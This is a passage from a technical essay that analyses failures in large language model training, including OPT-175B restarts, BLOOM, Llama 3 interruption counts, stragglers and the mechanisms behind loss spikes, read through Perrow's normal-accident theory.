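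Restart 12.41 used real SGD, but a bug disabled weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The engineers had wanted to keep it. The learning rate was probably also too low. Training stopped improving, and they returned to AdamW. The paper covers this episode in one short clause, reporting that the optimization "plateaued quickly". Someone who read only the paper might conclude that the team had tested SGD fairly.

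### Two kinds of trouble at once

Machine failures and unstable learning overlapped from the start. The eleventh attempt, in early November, became unstable within a few hundred steps. The engineers cut the learning rate to a quarter and tightened the gradient-clipping limit from 2.5 to 1.5. The third restart followed an uncorrectable memory error. The gradient norm was still spiking by the fifth restart, and they tightened the limit again, to 1.0. The instability began before the memory error and continued after it, so the error can't have been the original cause.

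The order is less helpful for restarts 12.17 to 12.34. During these, the team dealt with memory errors, lost processors, unexplained hangs, cloud storage problems and overflowing gradients. When the engineers restarted the job, they sometimes also reset the loss-scaling factor, hoping to avoid the next divergence. A restart could therefore change both how training went and which machines were in use. If training then went better, either change might explain it, or chance might.

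At Stanford, an audience member asked how the team could tell whether an error came from a bug, a setting or the hardware, and was told that there was no good method apart from trial and error and that some hardware faults could not be reproduced. According to Teague's notes, diagnosis was also difficult because many problems that appeared at full scale were hard to recreate on smaller systems, and because the engineers had no access to parts of the hardware and software they depended on. They chose most of their interventions by arguing among themselves, without a formal programme of experiments.

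There is little evidence that these failures combined in unforeseen ways. None of the accounts traces a divergence to a faulty machine. A processor that silently returned wrong numbers could have caused one without the team ever finding out, but that is true of any run of this period. The overlap clearly made diagnosis harder and took up the time of the same five people.

The model reached about 143,000 steps. If 33 days' worth of training took about 60 days, effective training time (the share of elapsed time spent on progress that is kept) was about 55 percent, and about 45 percent was lost. The survey puts the loss at 56 percent, presumably because it starts from a shorter estimate of how long a fault-free run would have taken. It attributes the loss to "handling various failures", which has to include failed processors, work discarded after divergences and the days spent on imitation SGD.

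### BLOOM, a calmer run of the same size

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than OPT. Its engineers trained it for about three and a half months, between March and July 2022, on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They used 384 A100 processors in 48 servers and kept another 32 processors in reserve. Hugging Face calls the training "a relatively smooth process".

According to the survey, BLOOM lost one or two processors a week on average, or about 15 to 30 over the whole run. OPT had about a hundred restarts in a shorter time on more than twice as many processors, and even per processor-hour its rate was several times higher. The comparison is rough because the BLOOM figure is for failed processors and the OPT figure is for restarts.

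BLOOM's engineers had already spent several months of 2021 training a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16. The loss kept diverging, and Hugging Face describes the result as a complete failure. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM team and Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, which had together trained a 530-billion-parameter model, also warned them against FP16. In January 2022, Olatunji Ruwase of the DeepSpeed project wrote a new optimizer for BF16, which has a wider range than FP16. The optimizer added up the gradients from successive micro-batches in full 32-bit precision so that BF16's rounding errors would not accumulate.

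Hugging Face credits BF16, among other improvements, with turning "a potential nightmare" into a calm run. BF16 probably explains much of the difference, because the same group had failed with a smaller model in FP16 and succeeded with a larger one in BF16, so size can't have been the main problem. OPT offers some support for this, since the 66-billion-parameter model that Meta trained alongside OPT-175B was even less stable. According to Teague, the OPT team came to regard not using BF16 as an oversight. The team's A100 processors supported the format.

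But much else was different. BLOOM's engineers had Jean Zay's administrators to look after the machine, and the teams behind Megatron, DeepSpeed and PyTorch helped with the software and fixed bugs. The OPT engineers rented their processors from a cloud company and had no dedicated operations staff apart from its customer support. BLOOM's engineers exchanged gradients over a separate network, so other users' traffic could not disturb the exchange, although they shared the storage system with others. BLOOM's training text covered 59 languages, while OPT's was mostly English.

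Number format could explain why BLOOM's loss was more stable than OPT-175B's, but it can't easily explain why fewer of its processors broke. That could be due to the age and quality of the equipment, the cooling or the cloud provider's maintenance, or the teams may simply have used different criteria for deciding that a machine was bad. The two runs differed in at least half a dozen ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. The 104-billion-parameter failure is more informative than OPT for separating these effects because more of the circumstances stayed the same, but even there the engineers changed several things at once.

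### Faults that hid or misled

Later runs had better number formats and tools, but faults could still be hard to recognize. The clearest example is the 2025 training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Five organizations ran the cluster. Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom operated the cloud service, Lablup supplied the software that manages the machines, VAST Data supplied the storage, and NVIDIA supplied the hardware.

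Early validation had shown no major problem, but on the full 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours when it should have taken minutes. No error indicated the cause. The training program's logs recorded only that the start was late, and the storage system's measurements didn't reveal which pattern of requests was slowing it down. Each server was receiving between 4 and 10 gigabytes a second, which looked normal.

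The teams then put their measurements from the training program, the scheduler, the network and the storage on one timeline. The program was supposed to read large files from beginning to end, but its requests had broken up into small, scattered reads by the time they reached the storage system. The storage system has to look up where the data are before it can serve each read. The lookup service could handle requests from a few servers, but 60 servers making them at once overwhelmed it, and processes spent their time waiting for access to the same files.

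The engineers made changes on both sides. They divided the files so that each process had its own, changed how far ahead the storage system read, and let programs continue while it deleted old files. Loading time fell from more than eight hours to less than eight minutes. Lablup concludes that tests on two to four servers can't predict how 60 will behave, and that no single team could have found the cause. The second claim is plausible, but Lablup is one of the companies whose monitoring system made the diagnosis possible.

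Hugging Face's 2025 training playbook reports that the company restarted the training of SmolLM3, a small open model, after finding an error, unrelated to load, in the random seeds of its tensor-parallel processors. A seed is a number that a program uses to generate random-looking values, including the model's initial weights. When several processors share a layer, each needs different initial weights for its slice. If they use the same seed, the slices can start as copies of one another, which wastes some of the layer's capacity. A model with this defect can still learn, so a falling loss doesn't rule it out.

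OpenAI reported in 2025 that many failures during the training of GPT-4.5 had seemed unrelated but turned out to come from a single bug in torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds up lists of numbers. In the OPT run, by contrast, the problems had several causes, and engineers could not separate their effects.

Engineers can also mistake a fault for something harmless. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter model by Marin, an open research project. The team saw spikes in the loss, but the model recovered within a few steps. Their own experience and most of the advice they received suggested that such spikes were fine if the model soon returned to its previous course. The model was also learning far more per unit of computation than their earlier test models, one of which had ended up level with Meta's Llama 3.1. They admit the comparison was imperfect, since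 the new model had different training text and a much larger batch size.

They nevertheless began to tighten gradient clipping, skip steps in which the loss or gradient was far outside its usual range, and limit the size of updates. Their first judgement had been reasonable, but the model's good results could show only that the spikes hadn't yet done obvious damage, which is less reassuring than knowing what caused them.

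### The four tests, case by case

No published study appears to have coded training logs by Perrow's criteria, so the following table is one reading of the cases.

| Episode | Damage beyond a unit | More than one failure | Unanticipated interaction | Not understood for a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT: a failed host | No | Usually not | No | Sometimes |
| OPT: the deleted cluster | Yes | Not shown | No | Apparently not |
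| OPT: the divergences | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| OPT: the imitation SGD | Yes, as lost progress | Yes | No | Yes |
| BLOOM: a failed processor | No | No | No | Not shown |
| The failed 104-billion-parameter run | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Solar Open: slow loading | Yes, as a delay | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| SmolLM3: the seed error | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5: the torch.sum bug | Probably | No | No | Yes |
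| Marin: the spikes | Unclear | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |

The fourth test is the easiest to pass, because engineers were confused in most of these cases, including several with a single cause. The GPT-4.5 bug must have looked much like a normal accident until the engineers found the faulty function.

Several failures in one episode aren't enough to make it a normal accident either, because Perrow's definition requires them to interact. The imitation SGD involved a parameter that wasn't what the engineers thought, then a bug in weight decay and probably a poor learning rate, but each spoiled a result by itself. On 23 October 2025, two servers in the Solar Open cluster failed during the same stoppage, one with a faulty link between its processors and the other with a memory error. Lablup's engineers judged the two failures independent, and such coincidences will happen with enough machines.

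OPT's divergences come closer to being normal accidents. The number format counts as a design failure, since the engineers would have corrected it if they had noticed the problem beforehand. It is less clear whether the learning rate counts. It was following its planned schedule, which would normally exclude it, but the planned peak was twice GPT-3's, even though the team was trying to match GPT-3's settings closely. If both count, they could well have interacted, since larger steps can produce larger activations, which overflow sooner in FP16 than in a format with a wider range.

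It is uncertain whether anyone had anticipated this, in much the same way as at Three Mile Island. The OPT team knew about overflow and had defended against it. Other teams were learning at about the same time that the defences were inadequate for very large models, but that hadn't changed OPT's design. If a team chose FP16 for a similar model today, any such divergences would fail the third test, because Hugging Face and Meta have both published what happened to them. The 2021 divergences count as a possible rather than a probable normal accident, because it is unclear whether more than one thing failed.

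Solar Open's slow loading is the best candidate for an unanticipated interaction. The training program and the storage system each worked, and early tests did not reveal the problem, which arose from how the two interacted at full scale. The engineers later corrected both, which is some reason to count two design failures, though an analyst who saw the file layout as the only real mistake would count one. The harm was slight, because the run started late but no trained weights were lost or damaged. The engineers did not have to act before they understood the problem, so they had time to call in four other organizations. The interaction was complex but the coupling was loose, a combination Perrow associated with universities.

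### What logs leave out

These accounts show the order of events clearly, which sometimes settles a question, as it did for the memory error in OPT's eleventh attempt. They also show what people believed when they acted. A loss curve can show that the learning rate dropped at a certain step, but readers need a written note to learn that the engineers were guessing. The imitation SGD would be almost impossible to detect if the team had not described it. It matters for Perrow's theory because operators who misread a system and then intervene are a large part of his account of Three Mile Island.

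Logs are much worse evidence of how often such things happen. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Resources*, list the public logbooks they knew of for training large language models and models that also handle images, with six for the years 2021 to 2023. Two came from BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, and one was an appendix to a paper on BloombergGPT, a model for finance. Many more teams than these trained large models in those years.

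These six accounts are unlikely to be typical. Most came from groups that wanted to share what they had learned, and a company that sells its models has less reason to publish its mistakes. On the other hand, a logbook may make a run look more troubled than it was, because engineers write more when something is going wrong. The accounts also leave out faults that nobody noticed. If a processor in the OPT cluster was returning wrong numbers undetected in December 2021, the 114-page logbook would contain at most the consequences, probably attributed to another cause.

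## Counts of interruptions: Llama 3 and other GPU clusters

Several companies have counted the failures on their clusters over weeks or months, providing evidence of how often training breaks down in general that logbooks can't provide. One of the most detailed counts is in Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for instance to upgrade firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected.

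### What stopped Llama 3

| Recorded cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
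| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU thermal parts and sensors | 6 | 1.4% |
| Other server parts and software dependencies | 16 | 3.8% |

Meta's Llama 3 paper attributes 30.1 percent of unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but its counts are 148 out of 419, or 35.3 percent. The error carries over into the paper's text, which attributes 58.7 percent of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems. The six GPU categories, including silent data corruption, add up to 268 interruptions, or 64 percent. Meta also attributes about 78 percent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Based on the counts, the hardware share is 77 percent without switches and cables and 85 percent with them.

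The interval between failures also depends on which interruptions one counts. Wan and colleagues write that hardware failures on Llama 3 occurred about every 2.78 hours. That figure is 54 days, or 1,296 hours, divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours, and GPU problems alone every 4.8 hours.

About three quarters of the unexpected interruptions each have one hardware component recorded as the cause. The designers understood how such failures unfold well enough to automate the recovery. Only three of the 419 interruptions required significant manual work. Meta doesn't describe those three, and they could have involved either several interacting faults or a single fault that was hard to fix.

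Meta saw few loss spikes and never had to intervene to correct a divergence, so the model's learning process seems to have caused little trouble. The table therefore covers mainly machines and software, the more linear part of a training run, and is weak evidence about the learning process.

The table also leaves out the midday slowdowns of 1 to 2 percent and the power swings of tens of megawatts, because neither stopped the job. In both cases, one subsystem affected another. Starting or stopping the job could also cause a power swing, so an ordinary GPU failure that stopped the job might disturb power across the whole site. Meta reports no damage from these swings, but if one had destroyed a power supply, the table would presumably list only a failed power supply.

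### From one processor to a hundred thousand

The number of failures grows with the number of processors, and a simple model shows how. Suppose each processor fails at random, independently of the others, with a mean time M between failures. Each one then fails at a rate of 1/M per hour, and N processors together fail at a rate of N/M. If any single failure stops the job, the job's mean time to failure (MTTF) is

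MTTF of the job = M / N.

One can also work backwards from a published count:

M = N × hours of running / number of failures.

Llama 3's training run had one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours or so (16,384 GPUs × 1,296 hours / 419 interruptions). At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs is interrupted about every three hours, even though a single GPU would run for nearly six years on average before causing an interruption.

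The table below applies the same arithmetic to other clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of data, covering 4 million jobs, from two Meta research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2. It gives failure rates per eight-GPU server. Lablup published the B200 figures in 2026.

| Run or cluster | GPUs | Events counted | GPU-hours per event |
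|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021–22 | 992 A100 | About 105 restarts in about 60 days | 13,600 |
| RSC-1, 2023–24 | 16,000 A100 | 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days | 29,500 |
| RSC-2, 2023–24 | 8,000 A100 | 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days | 82,000 |
| Solar Open cluster, 2025 | 504 B200 | 17 failures in 55 days | 39,000 |
| Llama 3 405B, published 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 50,700 |

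These figures are only roughly comparable. Meta's Llama 3 count includes every unexpected stop, even those due to software bugs. The OPT figure covers restarts that the team blamed on hardware, and two thirds of that figure is an estimate. Lablup's engineers counted failures on the cluster, mainly those the GPU driver reports. Kokolis and colleagues included only jobs on more than 128 GPUs and counted a failure if a server died or if a job crashed with a serious hardware warning.

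Chance also affects the counts, especially the B200 cluster's count of 17. If failures arrive at random, the long-run average for the same period could be anywhere from about 10 to 27, which corresponds to roughly 24,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours per failure. That range includes the Llama 3 result, so these counts are not good evidence that B200 processors are less reliable than H100s.

Counting deliberate stops can change the result even more. In one example from Wan and colleagues, a job on about 1,000 GPUs ran in 28 separate stretches over ten days, partly because engineers stopped it on purpose to change the code. With those stops included, the job restarted about once every 8,900 GPU-hours, which makes it look less reliable than OPT.

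At the Llama 3 rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research organization Epoch AI, gives the same estimate, and three minutes for a million GPUs. Epoch describes the rate as one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours, but that figure counts all 419 interruptions, including those caused by software bugs and broken switches. Counting only the GPU categories gives about 79,000 hours. The other rates in the table give a mean time to failure of 8 minutes (OPT) to 49 minutes (RSC-2) for a 100,000-GPU job. The projection is therefore accurate to within a factor of three or four, if nothing else changes with size.

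Kokolis and colleagues tested whether MTTF falls in proportion to job size. On RSC-1, the prediction closely matched the observed figures for jobs on 4 to 512 servers. They use the same failure rate to project an MTTF of 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes at 131,072. However, they report an MTTF of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, while their failure rate implies 28.8 hours and they give around 10 hours for jobs four times as large. The 7.9-hour figure probably measures something different, but they don't explain the gap.

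The match suggests that most failures come from single faults rather than from the interactions Perrow described. If most failures needed two processors to interact, the opportunities for failure would grow with the number of pairs, roughly as N², so doubling the size of a job would cut its MTTF to a quarter instead of a half. But the trend would look the same if interactions were rare or happened inside individual servers, so it doesn't rule them out.

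### How a failure gets a cause

Every count depends on a person or program deciding what caused each failure. Kokolis and colleagues explain their rule unusually clearly. Each server runs health checks every five minutes for problems such as GPU errors or missing storage. The researchers attribute a job's failure to any problem that a check detected in the job's last ten minutes or within five minutes after it ended. If several problems qualify, they report the most likely one, using rules of thumb for when a server should go in for repair. Some failures keep more than one attribution, and many have none, sometimes because the server stopped responding before any check could record a problem.

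The rule depends on timing, so it can mistake a coincidence for a cause. The engineers reduced this risk by tuning the checks until fewer than 1 percent of successful jobs encountered a failed check, though they acknowledge that they can observe only correlations. The rule can also miss a brief fault that leaves a job hanging until PyTorch's ten-minute limit expires, because the fault would have happened just before the rule's ten-minute window opened.

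Measured failure rates also depend on what operators look for. On RSC-1, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days over the year. Some of this variation was real, as a driver bug caused many failures in late 2023 and a handful of servers with bad network links caused another peak in the summer of 2024. But the measured rate also tended to rise when engineers added a new health check, because they could then detect failures that had probably been happening already.

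Two simultaneous warnings can come from a single fault. In 3 percent of hardware failures on RSC-1 and 5 percent on RSC-2, several events of similar priority occurred together. Many of these overlaps involve PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. On RSC-1, 43 percent of PCIe errors came with a driver code meaning that the GPU had dropped off this connection, which is what one would expect if one fault triggered both alarms. In addition, 2 percent of network-link failures on RSC-1 and 6 percent on RSC-2 coincided with GPU failures. The researchers suspect that PCIe may connect these too, but the data don't confirm it.

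Two breakdowns of faults published by ByteDance's engineers look very different. In *Minder*, Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined seven months of faults from 2023. They attributed 55.8 percent to hardware inside a server, 28 percent to software inside a server, 6 percent to machines that other servers could not reach, and the rest to other causes. GPU memory errors alone made up 38.9 percent. Wan and colleagues later counted incidents across 778,135 jobs over three months, and GPU memory errors made up only 0.3 percent. The largest category was "CUDA error", at 36.1 percent.

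GPU memory had probably not become a hundred times more reliable. Wan and colleagues sorted incidents by symptom, and a memory fault can appear as a CUDA error. Their count also includes jobs of every size and 9,582 deliberate restarts. Some symptoms, like timeouts, can have more than one cause. In one month's largest jobs, they traced 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access, and found that infrastructure had caused 21 and the engineers' own code had caused 41.

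The categories shift even within their paper. The table contains 39,687 failures with a clear error message and 6,096 without one, but the text gives 38,236 and 5,948. The table's totals match the text's exactly if you leave out the network errors and move the NaN values into the first group. The slip doesn't affect the paper's main findings, but it shows how easily totals can change when the same failures are counted and classified differently.

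Lablup relied on driver codes to identify failures, so its count leaves out other faults, including damaged cables, lost network cards and slowed PCIe connections. These faults and CUDA errors, which Lablup also excluded, made up 28 percent of the faults Deng and colleagues recorded. The B200 cluster may therefore have had more than the 17 failures Lablup counted.

Operators sometimes choose not to find the cause of a failure. ByteDance's recovery system gives priority to getting a job running again, so it retries the job when tests find nothing wrong. This resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. The system's designers assume that such faults are temporary, like a network link that briefly drops out.

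The system may also remove a whole group of machines when it can't tell which is at fault. In one case, a job hung while engineers were evaluating the model. The system removed six machines and restarted training, and several days of separate tests then showed that two of them had defective processor cores. Removing the whole group saves a lot of expensive computing time, but without those tests the record would have listed six suspect machines and no cause.

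### The same few machines

A few bad machines often cause much of the trouble, but the simple MTTF model treats all processors alike. On the B200 cluster, Lablup's engineers counted each decision to exclude a server from multi-machine jobs, across 224 training sessions over 73 days. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions.

An exclusion is weaker evidence than a failure, because operators exclude servers for slow performance or as a precaution as well as for confirmed faults. Operators repeatedly excluded at least two of the three worst servers for being slow. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues found that many researchers kept their own lists of servers to exclude, but being on a list did not correlate strongly with failing. Some of the concentration of exclusions on the B200 cluster could therefore reflect a server's bad reputation.

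Meta's engineers developed a more systematic way to find what they call lemon nodes, servers that repeatedly cause failures even though they pass routine checks. They combined each server's history of driver errors, repair requests, removals from service and failed jobs. The method identified 40 servers across the two clusters, and more than 85 percent of them then failed a hardware test. Lemon nodes made up 1.2 percent of RSC-1 and 1.7 percent of RSC-2. After the engineers began detecting them, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14 percent to 4 percent. The most common sources of failure were GPUs, main memory and PCIe connections.

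This finding favours ordinary equipment failure as the explanation. If removing some 40 defective servers prevents most large-job failures, those failures can't have depended mainly on obscure interactions. It also means that an average failure rate per GPU obscures the effect of a few bad servers. Two clusters with the same processors may have very different rates because one has a dozen more defective servers or because its operators find them sooner.

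But a bad server can cause more harm when failed jobs restart automatically. RSC-1 and RSC-2 are shared clusters, and their scheduler may stop low-priority jobs to make room for important ones. During the study, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed and went back into the queue 35 times. The scheduler made room for it by stopping 548 of other people's jobs, which had been using more than 7,000 GPUs. Stopping jobs to make room for restarted ones accounted for 16 percent of the work lost to hardware failures on RSC-1.

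This case comes closer to Perrow's idea of a normal accident than a dead GPU does. The damage spread far beyond one server, and it required both a recurring failure and a policy that allowed unlimited retries. But engineers already knew about crash loops, so the interaction was hardly unexpected. The classification also depends on what counts as the system, because most of the damage fell on other jobs in the cluster. An analyst who treats a single training run as the system would leave that damage out, and a table of interruptions for the 1,024-GPU job would show only the 35 failures.

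### Slow runs that never stop

Stragglers are common, but they are mostly missing from interruption counts because they slow a run without stopping it. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) estimates how fast ByteDance's training jobs would have run without them. By this estimate, stragglers made 42.5 percent of jobs at least 10 percent slower, and the worst-affected jobs wasted 45 percent of their processors' time.

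Lablup cites another study, by Wu and colleagues, in which 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had stragglers and took about 35 percent longer on average. The 59 and 42.5 percent figures are based on different job sizes and definitions of slowness, so they don't show that one group of clusters was worse. The causes may also differ. Lablup reports that the study that found 42.5 percent attributed most of the delay to uneven workloads and to pauses for garbage collection, when a program stops to free unused memory. Wu and colleagues looked for components that had slowed down.

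Sometimes a single slow component is enough. Deng and colleagues trace a case in which one PCIe connection slowed down in a job on 128 machines:

1. The connection's speed fell from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second.
2. Data piled up in that server's network card until its buffer was full.
3. The card sent out a burst of messages asking its neighbours to pause.
4. Network traffic on all the machines fell from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second, and their GPUs spent more time waiting.

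Engineers from several teams took 40 minutes to find the faulty machine. They checked the model settings, the network, the storage and the hardware, but did not promptly look at the one measurement that would have identified the machine. The system was tightly coupled, so the fault spread quickly and confused them for a while, but this was not a normal accident because only one thing had failed.

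*MegaScale* (2024), another account from ByteDance, describes a harder case. In a run on more than 10,000 GPUs, the engineers first found that about 0.5 percent of machines were much slower than the rest. Removing these made speed more consistent between runs, but each run still slowed down as it went on. No single machine appeared to be at fault. The time spent on the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer stayed the same, and the network ran at its usual speed.

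The engineers eventually found that processors were reaching the last collective operation of each step at different times. Small pauses in the code, including irregular garbage collection, delayed one processor, then another. The gap between them grew as the run continued, and every processor had to wait for the last one. When the engineers changed or removed the code responsible, the decline largely disappeared.

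In this case every machine worked, and the trouble came from small delays combining with the requirement to wait. The engineers took some time to understand the problem, which affected the whole run. Arguably only one thing failed, since the badly timed pauses could be called a single design fault repeated on thousands of processors, and the only damage was lost speed. Still, the case looks more like the interactions Perrow described than most of the 419 interruptions do, and a count of interruptions would not have included it.

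Tools meant to find faults can also slow a run. Wan and colleagues traced a drop in training speed to one of NVIDIA's diagnostic programs. As a side effect, the program had removed the operators' lock on the GPUs' clock frequency, so the GPUs slowed down. This was not a normal accident, because only the diagnostic program had failed.

### One cause per interruption

Taken at face value, the counts suggest that the interruptions are mostly component failures. Most entries list one broken part, failures increase roughly in proportion to the number of processors, and a few bad servers cause a large share of them. Wan and colleagues also write that failures in large jobs are typically independent and affect single machines, and they use that assumption to decide how many spare machines to keep.

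However, a table that allows only one cause per event can't record an interaction between causes. ByteDance's engineers describe one in *MegaScale*. Poor connections between network cards, cables and switches sometimes made a link go down for several seconds and then come back. The communication library's default time limit was too short for the link to recover, so the library reported a failure. Either a longer limit or better connections would have kept the run going, though with the longer limit it would have paused briefly. The engineers raised the limit and checked the quality of the connections more strictly.

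If the time limit counts as a design failure, two failures combined to stop the run. The engineers describe both fixes as lessons learned, which suggests they had not expected the problem. The damage was small, so the case passes Perrow's first test only if lost working time counts as damage to the run. It is a minor but plausible system accident. In a table like Meta's, it would have to be listed as either a network fault or a timeout. Some of Llama 3's 35 switch and cable failures could have a similar history, but we can't tell from the table.

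Engineers could count such cases if they recorded every condition that contributed to a failure and noted which ones would have been harmless alone. The multiple attributions at Meta's research clusters come closer to this, but they record which alarms went off together, and one fault can set off several alarms.

Even a few hidden interactions can matter. At the rate Perrow estimated for nuclear plants, two to four of the 419 interruptions would be system accidents. Llama 3's seven unexplained timeouts could easily include that many.

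## Experiments on loss spikes

A loss spike leaves no broken part for engineers to log, so counting interruptions can't show what caused it. Engineers can test possible causes by repeating the same training steps with one condition changed. The best-known experiment of this kind is in Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters.

### The same batches without the spike

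*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that PaLM's loss spiked dozens of times during training. Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, the ones the model had seen just before and during the spike. The spike did not recur. They later trained the model on the skipped batches and again saw no spike.

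The same batches didn't always cause spikes, so the state of the run, meaning the weights and the optimizer's running averages, must have mattered too. But the state alone wasn't enough, since training from the earlier checkpoint went smoothly on other data. Molybog and colleagues conclude that the spikes came from an interaction between the batch and the state.

The test does not rule out a passing hardware fault, which would produce the same results because it would be unlikely to recur in either rerun. Engineers could separate the two explanations by repeating the same batches from the same checkpoint on healthy machines. A spike that depends on the data and training state should then return.

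Hardware is an unlikely explanation for most of the spikes, though, because other teams have seen the same pattern on different equipment. Molybog's team at Meta trained a 546-billion-parameter model on GPUs instead of Google's own processors, with different code and training text, and the loss still spiked repeatedly. It usually recovered by itself within about a dozen steps, but for some spikes the engineers had to skip batches, as Google had. A 65-billion-parameter model had milder trouble, and models of 7 and 30 billion had no explosive spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that a model trained on molecules had sudden jumps in the loss under several random orderings of the data. That would be surprising if one unlucky sequence of batches were to blame.

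More recent work suggests an even larger role for the state of the run. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested Google's remedy on small models. When they skipped the batches that triggered a spike and restored the optimizer's earlier state, another spike followed a few steps later. Hiding as little as 0.2 percent of the tokens, those with the highest loss, removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. A run in this state seems fragile enough that many different batches could set off a spike. However, Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates to provoke the spikes, so their models may have been more fragile than PaLM.

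### Attention that saturates

Researchers have several explanations for how a run becomes fragile. A well-tested one involves attention, the part of a language model that decides which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Each attention layer contains several heads, which do this separately. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token i and another list called a key for each token j that it might attend to. It multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the attention logit

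z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where d is the length of each list. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into shares of attention that add up to 1:

share of token j = exp(z_ij) / (sum of exp(z_ik) over all tokens k).

Suppose an attention head assigns two tokens logits of 2 and 1. It then gives them 73 and 27 percent of its attention. If the logits grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, the split becomes 99.995 and 0.005 percent. The gradient that would correct this split is proportional to the product of the two shares, which falls from about 0.2 to 0.00005. The softmax has saturated, so the head can hardly learn to shift its attention to the other token.

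Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this instability at Google DeepMind in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. Teams had reported it only in very large models, which are too expensive to train many times. Wortsman and colleagues found that it also occurs in small models if the learning rate is high enough. They suspect that the attention logits grow so quickly because each is a product of a query and a key, so doubling the weights that produce both quadruples the logit.

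Qk-layernorm, the remedy that had worked in large models, also worked in small ones. It rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before the attention head multiplies them. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, thousands of times the peak rate of Llama 3.

Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. In their experiments, every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to this logit's growth with model size. Extrapolating the curve suggested that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without qk-layernorm would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

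Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not the fast spikes seen in PaLM. Saturation also doesn't explain why the logits grow, since they still grew when the researchers replaced the softmax with a different function. Large logits are not always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works well, so continued growth may be a better warning sign than size alone.

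### Adam after a quiet period

Another explanation concerns Adam, the optimizer that most large runs use in some form. It multiplies the learning rate by m / (√v + ε). Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, it updates the running averages m and v with each new gradient g as follows:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g².

The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly Adam forgets. Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and either 0.999 or 0.95 for β₂.

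Suppose a weight's gradients have been tiny for a long time, around 0.001 and as often negative as positive. Then m is close to 0, and v has decayed to 0.000001. If the gradient then jumps to 1, with β₂ at 0.999, m rises to 0.1 and v to only 0.001. The ratio of m to the square root of v is about 3.2, whereas a steady gradient of any size gives a ratio of 1. If the gradient stays at 1, the ratio climbs to about 6.6 over the next dozen steps, because m approaches 1 much faster than v does. Adam is dividing by an outdated measure of gradient size. With β₂ at 0.95, the first ratio is only 0.45, and it never rises much above 1.1.

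*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this pattern in a model of about 10 million parameters whose loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step in the affected parts of the model. This is almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to v. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes.

The same work connects the decay of v to a general limit on step size. Plain gradient descent overshoots the floor of a valley in the loss if the learning rate multiplied by the curvature exceeds 2. As v shrinks, Adam's effective step size grows, so a valley that was safe a thousand steps earlier can become too steep.

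*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates the limit using a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a loss of (w₁w₂ − 1)² / 2. The curvature across the valley floor is w₁² + w₂². If training starts in a steep part of the valley with a learning rate of 0.95, each step lands higher on the opposite wall, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then settle in a flatter part, where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of 2 / 0.95, or 2.11. This looks like a spike that recovers by itself. The paper leaves open whether the spikes in large runs work this way.

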